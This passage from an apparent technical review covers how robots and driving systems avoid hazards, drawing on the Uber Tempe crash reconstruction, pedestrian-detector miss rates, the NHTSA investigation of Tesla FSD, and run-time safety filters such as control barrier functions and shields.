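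The contact labels come from a simulator. The researchers collected 1,500 recordings for each group of four tasks, half of them with collisions. On recordings kept out of training, the evaluator's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.97. These scores are far better than ShieldVLA's, but the tests are very different. SafeDojo's evaluator learned from contact labels for individual steps, in the same kinds of scene it was tested on.

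To update the policy, the system generates 16 possible courses of action from the same starting point. The cost of each is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. The algorithm compares each course's reward and cost with the group averages and combines the two comparisons using a learned weight. The cost limit is 0.2.

This limit tolerates brief contact. If the evaluator assigns a probability of 1 to the arm touching an obstacle during each of three steps, and 0 during every other step, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19. This trajectory still scores worse than one that avoids the obstacle, but it does not raise the weight on safety.

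The researchers trained with obstacles near the target object and also tested with obstacles farther away, in the arm's path. For comparison, they applied SafeVLA's method to the same starting model. They also compared against WoVR, which uses a world model without a safety cost. A success counts as "safe" if there is no contact with the obstacle.

| Method | Near target: success | Safe success | In path: success | Safe success | Real arms: success | Safe success |
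|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 39.0% | 52.1% | 43.4% | 20% | 10% |
| WoVR | 50.6% | 37.6% | 50.1% | 44.0% | 66% | 22% |
| SafeVLA's method | 54.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 49.5% | 40% | 36% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% | 49.6% | 76% | 70% |

In simulation, SafeDojo led SafeVLA's method by eight percentage points, but the lead disappeared when the obstacles moved in the same simulator. The lead was much larger on real arms, where SafeDojo had 35 safe successes in 50 trials and SafeVLA's method had 18. Each of the five real tasks had a box in the way, and the SafeDojo paper advises caution because the number of trials was modest. The system was adapted with 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no recordings of accidents on the real arms.

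SafeDojo can miss a hazard in two places. The contact evaluator learned from collisions with the obstacles in its recordings, so it may give a low probability of contact for an object unlike any of them. The video generator may also blur or drop a small object after several rounds of predicting from its own output, and the policy would then practise in a scene without it. The researchers acknowledge that such errors can accumulate. They also note that the labels record only whether contact occurred, so a light brush against cardboard counts as much as a blow to a glass.

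### Obstacles that a model represents but does not avoid

The starting model in SafeDojo was trained only on collision-free demonstrations. In simulated tests with obstacles near the target, it still touched the obstacle in a quarter of its successful attempts. WoVR completed 33 of its 50 real trials and touched a box in the arm's path in 22 of those. The cameras probably captured the box because of its position, but we can't tell from the collisions alone whether these models failed to recognise it or recognised it and reached past it without avoiding contact.

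In three of ShieldVLA's five environments, Tayal and Nambi built the safety critic on the vision-language-action model's own image encoder. They froze the encoder while the critic trained, so only a small network on top of it could learn to tell safe situations from dangerous ones. Training against that critic cut the reaching arm's cost from 45.0 to 3.5. The critic could hardly have guided the arm around the cylinder if the encoder had not already represented it in some form. The model trained without safety costs had the same encoder but kept violating the safety rule.

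This suggests that the policy already had the features it needed to avoid the cylinder before safety training but did not use them properly. The evidence is indirect, because Tayal and Nambi don't report how accurately the critic distinguishes safe from unsafe frames in the arm's environment, and information in the encoder may get lost before it reaches the part of the network that chooses the action. Training a classifier on the activations just before the action output, in the model without safety training, could check this. If the classifier could locate the cylinder, the collisions would be failures to act on available information, which a penalty is well suited to correcting.

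### Heat and other hazards that colour cameras miss

Pretraining on photographs can't help a policy detect a hazard that photographs don't show. Zhang and colleagues give active stovetops as an example of dangerous equipment, but a recently switched-off glass hob can look the same hot or cold. If contact incurred a cost only when the hob was hot, SafeVLA couldn't tell the two states apart using its colour cameras. Its rule avoids this problem by assigning a cost to contact with any object on the list, whether hot or cold.

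Safe-Night VLA, a 2026 system by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, adds thermal sensing to a vision-language-action model. A thermal image distinguishes a hot hob from a cold one, so the policy can in principle detect the hazard from its inputs. It may need extra training to do so, since an encoder trained on ordinary photographs has had little exposure to thermal images. *SafeDojo* notes that such systems need special sensors, and it classes Safe-Night VLA with methods that use hand-designed safety mechanisms rather than those that learn safety from data. The system therefore improves sensing but does not show that penalties alone can teach a network to avoid heat.

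### No people among the hazards

None of the experiments with SafeVLA, ShieldVLA or SafeDojo includes people as hazards. The robots have to avoid furniture, walls, household objects, cylinders and boxes, none of which moves unless pushed. Zhang and colleagues cite harm to humans as a reason for their work, but none of their five unsafe events involves a person.

Pretraining should make people comparatively easy to recognise, because they appear in so many captioned pictures, but the safety costs would be a problem. SafeVLA's published rules would not penalise hitting a person in the middle of an open room, just as they would not penalise driving into the chair. ShieldVLA's scoring model would probably treat a person as an obstacle, but it rates single frames, and none of its questions covers whether the obstacle is about to move. SafeDojo's contact evaluator has no recordings of people to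 learn from, and its video generator would have to predict where a person will step next.

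## Road vehicles that failed to recognise or respond to people

Unlike the robots in the previous section, cars on public roads have to avoid people. When a car driven by software kills somebody, investigators can sometimes recover what its sensors registered and what the software did next. They did so after an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

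### The last six seconds in Tempe

Herzberg was crossing away from any crosswalk at about ten at night, on a dry road with street lighting. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, was travelling at about 45 miles per hour (72 km/h). The table follows *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's records.

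| Seconds before impact | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
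| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Emergency; braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Alert to the operator, plan to slow gradually |

The human operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. Herzberg walked steadily across the road for more than four seconds, but after each change of class the software treated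 her as an object that had just appeared.

Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough either. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. If it kept classifying them as pedestrians, it could still use their speed to predict that they would cross. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

The SUV could have avoided Herzberg without recognising her as a person. Her successive positions showed that something was moving towards the SUV's lane, which is a reason to slow down whether it is a person, a bicycle or an unknown object. But the system was designed so that it could use her earlier positions only while her classification stayed the same.

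### Why the SUV did not brake in time

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the SUV brake violently, so they programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The SUV would then brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision without decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared or increasing its deceleration by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

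By a rough calculation, stopping from 45 miles per hour within those limits takes about 42 metres. The SUV was about 100 metres away when its lidar first registered Herzberg, and about 22 metres away when the software identified an emergency. By the same calculation, braking within the limits then would have reduced the speed at impact only to between 30 and 35 miles per hour. The pause made matters worse, but the software's wrong predictions had already used up most of the available time.

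Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the simulations, this slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

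The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. If the company's estimate is right, the SUV's existing sensors were good enough to do this.

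The SUV relied on perception software and programmed rules rather than a policy trained by penalties. The software, of a kind that developers normally train on labelled examples, gave each object a class, and the rules used that class to predict the object's path and determine whether to brake. The separate stages make it possible to tell where the system failed. Under the three conditions for trained avoidance, the SUV sensed Herzberg early, never recognised her as a pedestrian, and acted too late on what it did recognise.

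### How often detectors miss people

Uber's software registered an object, but a detector working from camera images may not mark a person at all. Researchers measure how often this happens with the *miss rate*, the share of people in a set of images whom the detector fails to mark.

Detectors are much more likely to miss pedestrians who are partly hidden. On KITTI, a widely used set of driving images, a detector tested in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. The hidden pedestrians were also further away on average (16.9 metres compared with 13.2), so distance may explain part of the gap.

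*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested several detectors on street images from European cities and found that hiding any joint, from ankle to nose, significantly raised the miss rate. The detectors also missed more people seen from the side than from the front or back. People crossing the road are usually side-on to approaching cars, so this weakness affects people who are especially likely to be in a car's way.

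Pedestrian detectors can miss children much more often than adults, even when both are in plain view. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on four sets of street images in which they had labelled pedestrians as children or adults. They included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. The miss rate was 20.14% higher for children than for adults, apparently in percentage points. The overall gaps were 1.19% between women and men and 0.44% between people with dark and light skin, although at night the detectors missed noticeably more women than men.

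*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) compared the 24 best-performing methods and found that all of them missed more children than adults. It suggests that this is because the training images contain few children, and because children are smaller and move in more varied ways, such as running, playing and bending down.

The effect of light and weather is harder to isolate. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 images taken in clear daylight and tested them in fog, rain and snow and at night. Average precision fell by up to 62.90% at night. This measure takes false detections into account as well as missed objects, so the drop is not a miss rate. It also gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people. Because the night images contain 829 people but only 22 trucks,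 results for a few trucks can change the overall figure substantially. The test images also come from a different dataset, so some of the drop may be due to differences other than light and weather.

Distant people are harder to detect, because someone twice as far away appears half as tall in the image and detectors do poorly on small figures. But missing a person 60 metres away matters less than missing one close to the car, because the car may still detect them a second later. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) therefore separates pedestrians within braking distance from those further off. For a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road, it puts the boundary at 22 metres.

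These results are for single images, but a moving car receives many images of the same person. The chance that it misses the person in every image is lower than the single-image miss rate, though perhaps not by much if the cause persists, as when a parked van hides a child's legs in frame after frame.

### Why avoidance may not extend to people the detector misses

A hypothetical car learns from collision penalties, and its only information about people is a detector's output. The detector raises no false alarms but misses 10% of adults and 30% of children, roughly the gap that Li and colleagues measured. Somebody steps into the road in one trial out of a hundred, and one in ten of these people is a child.

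Even if the policy learns to brake every time for people the detector marks, it will still hit 10% of the adults and 30% of the children who step out, because the detector misses them and the policy receives the same input as for an empty road. It hits 12% of people overall, so reporting only that figure would obscure the much greater danger to children.

This car has the same problem as the one that had no feature for recognising ambulances. Raising the penalty far enough would only keep it from driving at all, as with the doorway robot.

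A policy that receives the camera images directly has a better chance, since a child in plain view changes the image. Penalties for hitting children could then teach the network to recognise them. But if children appear in few training trials, the network will receive few of these penalties, and what it has learned about adults may not carry over to somebody who is half as tall and moves differently. The measurements above come from detectors, not from policies trained with penalties, so we can't use them to estimate how large this effect would be.

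### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), uses only cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. Tesla has described the versions released since early 2024 as a neural network trained on driving video, which makes them much closer to a learned policy than Uber's programmed rules were.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2024, after four reports of crashes in which Tesla's FSD was in use and visibility was poor. In one of them, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. That crash happened in November 2023, before Tesla released its newer design. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). This is the last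 stage before the agency either closes a case or presses for a recall (Electrek, 2026). It does not mean that the agency has found the cars defective.

FSD includes a *degradation detection system*, which should detect when conditions impair the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether it fails to do so. This alleged defect is narrower than a failure to detect people, and involves a different recognition problem. Strong glare may remove every trace of a person from an image, but the glare itself is usually obvious. Software can therefore detect that the image is unreliable, and slow down or hand over to the driver, without identifying what the glare is hiding.

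NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that by March the agency had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. The agency learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

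Tesla started developing an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it submitted its report of the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

These findings support the concern about warnings, but they include no second-by-second record like the one from Tempe. They don't show whether the cameras captured any trace of the pedestrian who died, or how the network processed it. The nine crashes also don't give a crash rate, because that would require the distance driven with FSD in similar conditions.

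In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for mileage in each driving mode and why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also asked whether attempts to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility led to more missed hazards. Uber faced the same trade-off when it programmed its one-second pause.

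Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. As far as the public record shows, the agency has not closed the case or requested a recall since then.

More crashes have been reported, but their causes are less certain. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three fatal crashes in which FSD or Tesla's older Autopilot was reportedly in use. That doesn't establish that the software caused them or that visibility was poor. Another Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California in October, and the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

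### Cameras alone, or with lidar and radar

In 2021 Tesla began moving its cars from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that additional sensors can make a car less safe because the software has to choose between conflicting readings. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes his case for switching the radar off. In April 2025 Tesla said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on which cars had the technique.

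The Tempe crash lends some support to the worry about conflicting sensors. Radar detected Herzberg first and estimated her speed. When lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no history, so it lost the useful information from radar and could not determine her speed. But a rule for combining the readings caused this loss, and Uber later changed that rule without removing a sensor.

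Competitors and many experts have warned that cameras alone may not be reliable enough in poor visibility, according to TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe*. Waymo's robotaxis also use laser sensors (lidar). The argument for adding sensors is that lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light, and radar waves pass through fog and dust much better than visible light does. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) makes a similar case for using thermal cameras, which register body heat, to detect young pedestrians at night and in bad weather. Musk has conceded that cameras don't work optimally in the dark and have trouble with small animals on unlit roads, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*.

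The Tempe crash is also independent evidence for this side. Lidar detected Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact, but she becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before. The SUV was moving fast enough to cover about 40 metres in that time, barely the distance it needed to stop. The comparison probably makes cameras look worse than they are, because NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the video. A more sensitive camera might have detected her sooner.

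Those extra three seconds did not save Herzberg, because the software misjudged where she was going. Lidar and radar can help when cameras miss a person, but they help much less when the system detects the person and misjudges their path. Mahin and colleagues add that cars with lidar and radar still need cameras to recognise what kind of road user is ahead.

A fair test would compare the same cars with and without radar, in the same fog and glare. Tesla may have such data. NHTSA has asked the company for any validation work on reduced visibility from before and after it switched to cameras alone, and for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public, so outsiders can't tell which situations it covers or how often radar made a difference.

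### What Tesla has not disclosed about training

Most of the investigation file is not public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the investigation were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. In March 2026, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asked the agency to keep the company's data on eight of the reported incidents confidential.

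In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for some of the missing information: how many examples it used to train and test two versions of its visibility failsafe, how many of those examples showed fog, glare or dust, and how often the failsafe missed a degraded image or raised a false alarm. The failsafe is the software that warns the driver. NHTSA did not ask for the same details about the network that drives the car.

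It is unknown whether Tesla's training penalises coming close to people, how any such penalty compares with the reward for making progress, who or what labels the dangerous moments, or how often the training data included a person whom the cameras barely captured. If a Tesla doesn't brake for somebody in low sun, the image may contain no trace of the person, or the network may have missed a faint one. Either could happen whether training used a heavy collision penalty or none.

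## Filters that correct the policy during operation

A *run-time filter* checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces dangerous ones. Volvo's emergency braking, which was off during the Tempe crash, could have served as one. Several research groups argue that a trained robot should always have such a filter, because penalties make dangerous actions rarer but don't rule them out. *VLSA* adds that a policy's safety in unfamiliar surroundings is limited by how well its network generalises. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that an agent without a filter has to take a dangerous action before it can learn that the action is dangerous.

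To avoid a hazard, a robot must sense it, recognise it and respond to it. A filter takes over the response. Once the filter detects a hazard, a rule determines what the robot does, so the response no longer depends on training. The filter's protection still depends on whether it can sense and recognise the hazard from its own inputs.

### Control barrier functions

Many filters for drones and robot arms use a control barrier function, the rule that Wang and colleagues turned into a training cost. For a robot driving straight at a wall at distance d, with a safety margin m and h = d − m, the rule limits how fast h may shrink:

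rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The distance shrinks at the robot's speed u, so the rule becomes u ≤ α(d − m). With a margin of 0.5 metres and α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres away and up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away, and it must stop at 0.5 metres.

The filter chooses the permitted speed closest to the one the policy proposed:

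u_safe = min( u_policy, α(d − m) )

At a distance of 1 metre, the filter leaves a proposed speed of 0.3 metres per second unchanged but reduces 2 metres per second to 0.5. If the action has several components, such as a gripper's velocity in three dimensions, a program finds the permitted action with the smallest squared difference from the proposed one. A robot that starts outside the margin never enters it, provided it can follow the filter's commands and d is correct.

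If the sensor reports d + e instead of d, the filter permits speeds up to α(d + e − m), and the robot comes to rest at a distance of m − e. An overestimate of 20 centimetres makes the robot stop 30 centimetres from the wall instead of 50. With an error of 60 centimetres, the filter still permits a speed of 0.1 metres per second when the robot reaches the wall. If the sensor misses the wall altogether, the filter leaves every action unchanged.

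A designer who knows the largest possible error can add it to the margin, but this uses up space. An extra 20 centimetres on each side takes 40 centimetres from a doorway that may be only 90 centimetres wide.

### CARE: a filter that uses the policy's own camera

*CARE* (Kim, Sim and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for robots that navigate with a single colour camera. The team combined it with NoMaD and ViNT, two pretrained policies that turn images into a short path. Both policies learned from recorded driving, not from collision penalties.

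CARE sends the policy's current image to another pretrained network, which estimates the distance to everything in it. A program uses these estimates to mark the nearest obstacles on a map of the area ahead. Each marked point pushes the path away with a force proportional to the inverse cube of its distance, so an obstacle at half the distance pushes eight times as hard. The program then rotates the whole path, up to a maximum angle. If the new heading requires a sharp turn, the robot turns on the spot before driving on, because it could otherwise see obstacles outside the camera's current view too late. Unlike a control barrier function, this method has no guarantee.

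In one test, robots explored a small area containing ten plastic boxes, driving at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The table shows the average distance they drove before the first collision, over 20 trials each.

| Robot | Camera's field of view | NoMaD alone | NoMaD with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoBot | 170° | 2.02 m | 21.67 m |
| TurtleBot4 | 89.5° | 1.39 m | 4.55 m |
| RoboMaster | 120° | 2.91 m | 8.52 m |

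In another test, people stepped into the LoCoBot's path from the side, overtook it and stopped, or walked up to it from the front. The robot hit them in 55 of 60 trials without CARE and in none of 60 trials with it, though the true collision rate with CARE could still be as high as about 5%.

The filter had no sensor of its own, so the camera images must have contained enough information to avoid these people. The policies had failed either to recognise them or to act on what they recognised. Kim and colleagues observed that the unfiltered robots sometimes turned away slightly, but not far enough, which suggests that at least some of the failures happened after the policy had recognised the person.

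CARE uses the same camera as the policy, so it has the same blind spots. The RoboMaster's camera is at the front and passes an obstacle before the body has finished turning, so the side of the robot can hit the obstacle. Glass, reflections and plain surfaces can cause wrong distance estimates. The network can also mistake the floor for an obstacle, which makes the robot swerve unnecessarily.

### VLSA: an extra depth sensor and a named obstacle

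*VLSA*, published in December 2025, describes AEGIS, a filter for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. To find the obstacle, AEGIS goes through these steps:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. A detector finds that object in the image.
3. Depth readings from this camera and an additional sensor behind the scene give the object's position as a cloud of points.
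4. After removing outliers, a program encloses the points in the smallest ellipsoid that contains them.

Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The distance between the two ellipsoids is h, and a control barrier function corrects the gripper's movements. The calculation takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

The researchers tested the filter with a model called π₀.₅ in 1,600 simulated episodes, with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. The filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%, and the share of completed tasks from 57.8% to 67.5%. Task completion rose partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles, which then hid the target.

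The paper proves that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids enclose both completely, yet almost a third of the episodes included a collision. The researchers mainly blame perception: the vision-language model named the wrong object, the detector misplaced it, or the program removed too many points. Removing too many points has the same effect as the error e. The program discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre, so a jug's handle could end up outside the ellipsoid. The filter also constrains only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

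The extra depth sensor gives AEGIS information that the policy lacks, but it can't compensate if the vision-language model names the wrong object. If the model names the milk carton and overlooks a glass, the filter will ignore the glass even if the sensor records it perfectly.

### A shielded drone in a forest

In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) combined a trained policy with a filter on a quadrotor. The policy receives a depth image of 100 by 60 pixels, the drone's motion and the direction of the goal. The filter uses the same depth camera to find the nearest obstacle point, so it has no separate source of information about obstacles.

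A drone can't change its velocity instantly, so a rule about speed alone would come too late. The filter instead limits the acceleration a. With r as the vector from the drone to the obstacle point and B = |r|² − r_safe², it requires

B̈ + α₁Ḃ + α₀B ≥ 0

where Ḃ is the rate at which B changes and B̈ is the rate at which Ḃ changes. The faster the drone approaches, the earlier the filter makes it brake or turn.

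During training, the researchers also penalised violations of a simpler barrier rule, using exact distances from the simulator's map. A separate reward for progress along the shortest route around obstacles taught the drone to avoid dead ends. Each entry in the table is the share of 400 simulated flights that reached the goal without a collision.

| Training and filter | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
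|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for straight-line progress | 52% | 35% | 21% | 0% |
| Reward for progress along the route | 62% | 68% | 56% | 44% |
| Route reward and barrier penalty | 85% | 94% | 52% | 37% |
| Route reward, barrier penalty and filter | 89% | 100% | 75% | 48% |

The penalty helped a lot at low speeds but slightly reduced success at high speeds, where the filter made the larger difference. The filter changed the policy's action in 13% of steps in complex scenes. The researchers did not test the filter on a policy trained without the barrier penalty, so we can't tell how well it would work on its own.

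More than half of the flights at 9 metres per second failed despite the filter. One likely reason is that the published calculation sets no upper limit on acceleration, so the filter can command more acceleration than the rotors can produce. At a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, the drone needs 0.45 metres to stop from 3 metres per second and 4 metres to stop from 9 metres per second.

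The physical drone flew through a forest at up to 7.5 metres per second. In simulated tests with moving obstacles, which were absent from training, 64% of flights succeeded. Zhang and colleagues report that most failures occurred when obstacles came from outside the camera's view, where neither the policy nor the filter could detect them.

*SIGN* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) partly separates the policy's inputs from the filter's. The drone's policy receives colour images, and its filter receives depth readings from the same camera unit. The filter is a trained network that predicts the probability of a collision and slows or turns the drone if that probability exceeds one half. In 90 simulated flights among poles, the drone reached its goal safely 96.7% of the time, and the filter corrected 12.7% of its actions. Inaccurate predictions caused most of the three failures. A simple steering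 rule proposed the actions in these flights, so the test did not measure how well the filter works with the trained policy.

### Shields that track every possible state

When a robot doesn't know where the hazard is, it has no distance to put into a control barrier function. Carr and colleagues therefore use a shield that lists every state consistent with the robot's observations and actions so far. Unlike the belief that Bayes' rule produces, this list contains no probabilities. After action a and observation z, the new list is

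B′ = { s′ : some s in B can lead to s′ under a, and s′ can produce z }

The shield allows an action only if, whatever the robot observes next, it will still have a guaranteed way to avoid disaster from every state on the new list.

If a person walks behind the door frame, the delivery robot's shield treats the person as possibly still there until an observation rules it out. This makes the shield very cautious. The detector in the first section missed one person in ten, so the shield can never rule out a person just because the detector reports nothing. If going through the doorway while someone is there counts as a disaster, the shield will block every passage, even though the doorway is empty in 98.8% of the trials where the detector reports nothing.

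Building the shield requires a model of every possible transition and every observation each state can produce, but not their probabilities. If the shield only has to prevent disasters, the model can include transitions that never happen, but it must not omit any that do. If the shield also has to keep the goal within reach, the model's transitions must match the real ones exactly. For example, if the model assumes that people move at most one grid cell per step and somebody moves two, the true state may be missing from the list of possible states, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

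Carr and colleagues tested this in six grid games. An agent without a shield violated the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 episodes during training and 1,023 afterwards, while an agent with a shield never violated it. The shield also sped up learning, because the agent no longer lost most of its episodes to early crashes.

The number of possible lists doubles with every additional state, so a world with 37 states has about 137 billion. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, reduce the work by dividing the world into parts, such as the four quarters of a maze. They compute a shield for each part and allow an action only if all the shields permit it. For a maze with 257 states, this cut the computing time from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. For a maze with 401 states, computing a single shield exceeded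 the time limit, while computing the separate shields took 1,605 seconds. A home with moving people has far more states than either maze.

### Industrial robots and the protective distance

Factories have long used separate safety systems to protect people from robots. A new edition of the main international standard, ISO 10218, was published in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its integration, commissioning, operation and maintenance in a workplace (ISO, 2025). Part 2 now includes the contents of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work close to people, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Part 1 excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025), so it would not apply to most of the household robots in the earlier sections.

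One of the methods in Part 2 is *speed and separation monitoring*. The robot must keep far enough from a person that it can always stop before a collision, and the system updates this distance whenever either of them moves, as *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* explains. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

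S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds to stop. The other values in the table are also illustrative.

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped: 1.6 × 0.5 | 0.80 m |
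| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts braking: 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | Braking distance of the robot | 0.20 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it | 0.10 m |
| Z_d | Uncertainty about the person's position | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | Uncertainty about the robot's position | 0.02 m |
| S_p | Protective distance | 1.32 m |

The terms Z_d and Z_r add the sensor error to the margin. If a less accurate sensor raises Z_d to 40 centimetres, the protective distance grows to 1.62 metres. Delays increase the distance even more. If a neural network takes 0.5 seconds to find the person instead of 0.1, the distance grows from 1.32 to 2.36 metres, because the person and the robot keep moving in the meantime. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the calculation has to use the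 longest possible delay, not the average.

Z_d accounts for errors in the measured position of a person the sensor has detected, but not for a person the sensor misses. Safety standards therefore also set requirements for the reliability of the sensing system, including its behaviour when hardware fails. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 states these requirements more explicitly, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. Many factories use laser scanners that respond to any object in a monitored area. These scanners don't need to recognise people, so they avoid the high miss rates of pedestrian detectors, but they also stop the robot when a cart passes.

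In the example above, S_h alone would be 1.25 metres at the top speed of the people in Habitat. Such a filter would have stopped the robot for much of the time it was meant to be following a person closely, and the simulated person would still have walked into it.

### The case for relying on training

Those who favour training argue that a filter can stop a robot needlessly. CARE made some journeys take up to 24% longer, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their filter sometimes kept the drone from making progress at low speed. In a crowd, a filter that enforces a fixed distance from everyone can cause the freezing robot problem. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* leaves the robot's stopping distance out of its calculation because its framework is meant to keep the robot from having to stop.

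They also object that a filter covers only the hazards that somebody specified. A rule about distance treats a stable cup and a precariously balanced one alike, while SafeVLA's training also penalized the policy when a balanced object fell. This advantage of training is smaller than it seems, because somebody has to specify the penalties too, and it is unknown whether SafeVLA would avoid a kind of hazard it was never penalized for.

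The objection about planning is better supported. A control barrier function checks only the next action, so it can stop a drone in front of a U-shaped wall but doesn't find the way round. Zhang and colleagues taught the policy to find the way round by rewarding progress along the route, which raised success at 7 metres per second from 21% to 56% without any filter. A filter could also do little in the narrow passages where Scofano and colleagues' robot ran out of room, whereas a trained policy could learn to wait outside. A shield looks more than one action ahead, but only within a model that somebody has to supply.

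A filter can also lead the policy into situations it was not trained for. AEGIS sometimes raised the arm to heights rare in the policy's training, and the arm then behaved erratically. In the longest tasks with full control of the arm, the filter reduced collisions but also lowered the completion rate from 54.3% to 46.3%.

### Training a policy together with its filter

A designer can train the policy to avoid hazards early and use the filter for the cases the policy gets wrong, as on the forest drone. The policy then plans the route, and the filter intervenes only near obstacles. The designer can also include the filter's corrections in training, so that the policy learns to continue from wherever they leave the robot. *VLSA* recommends adding such situations to the training data.

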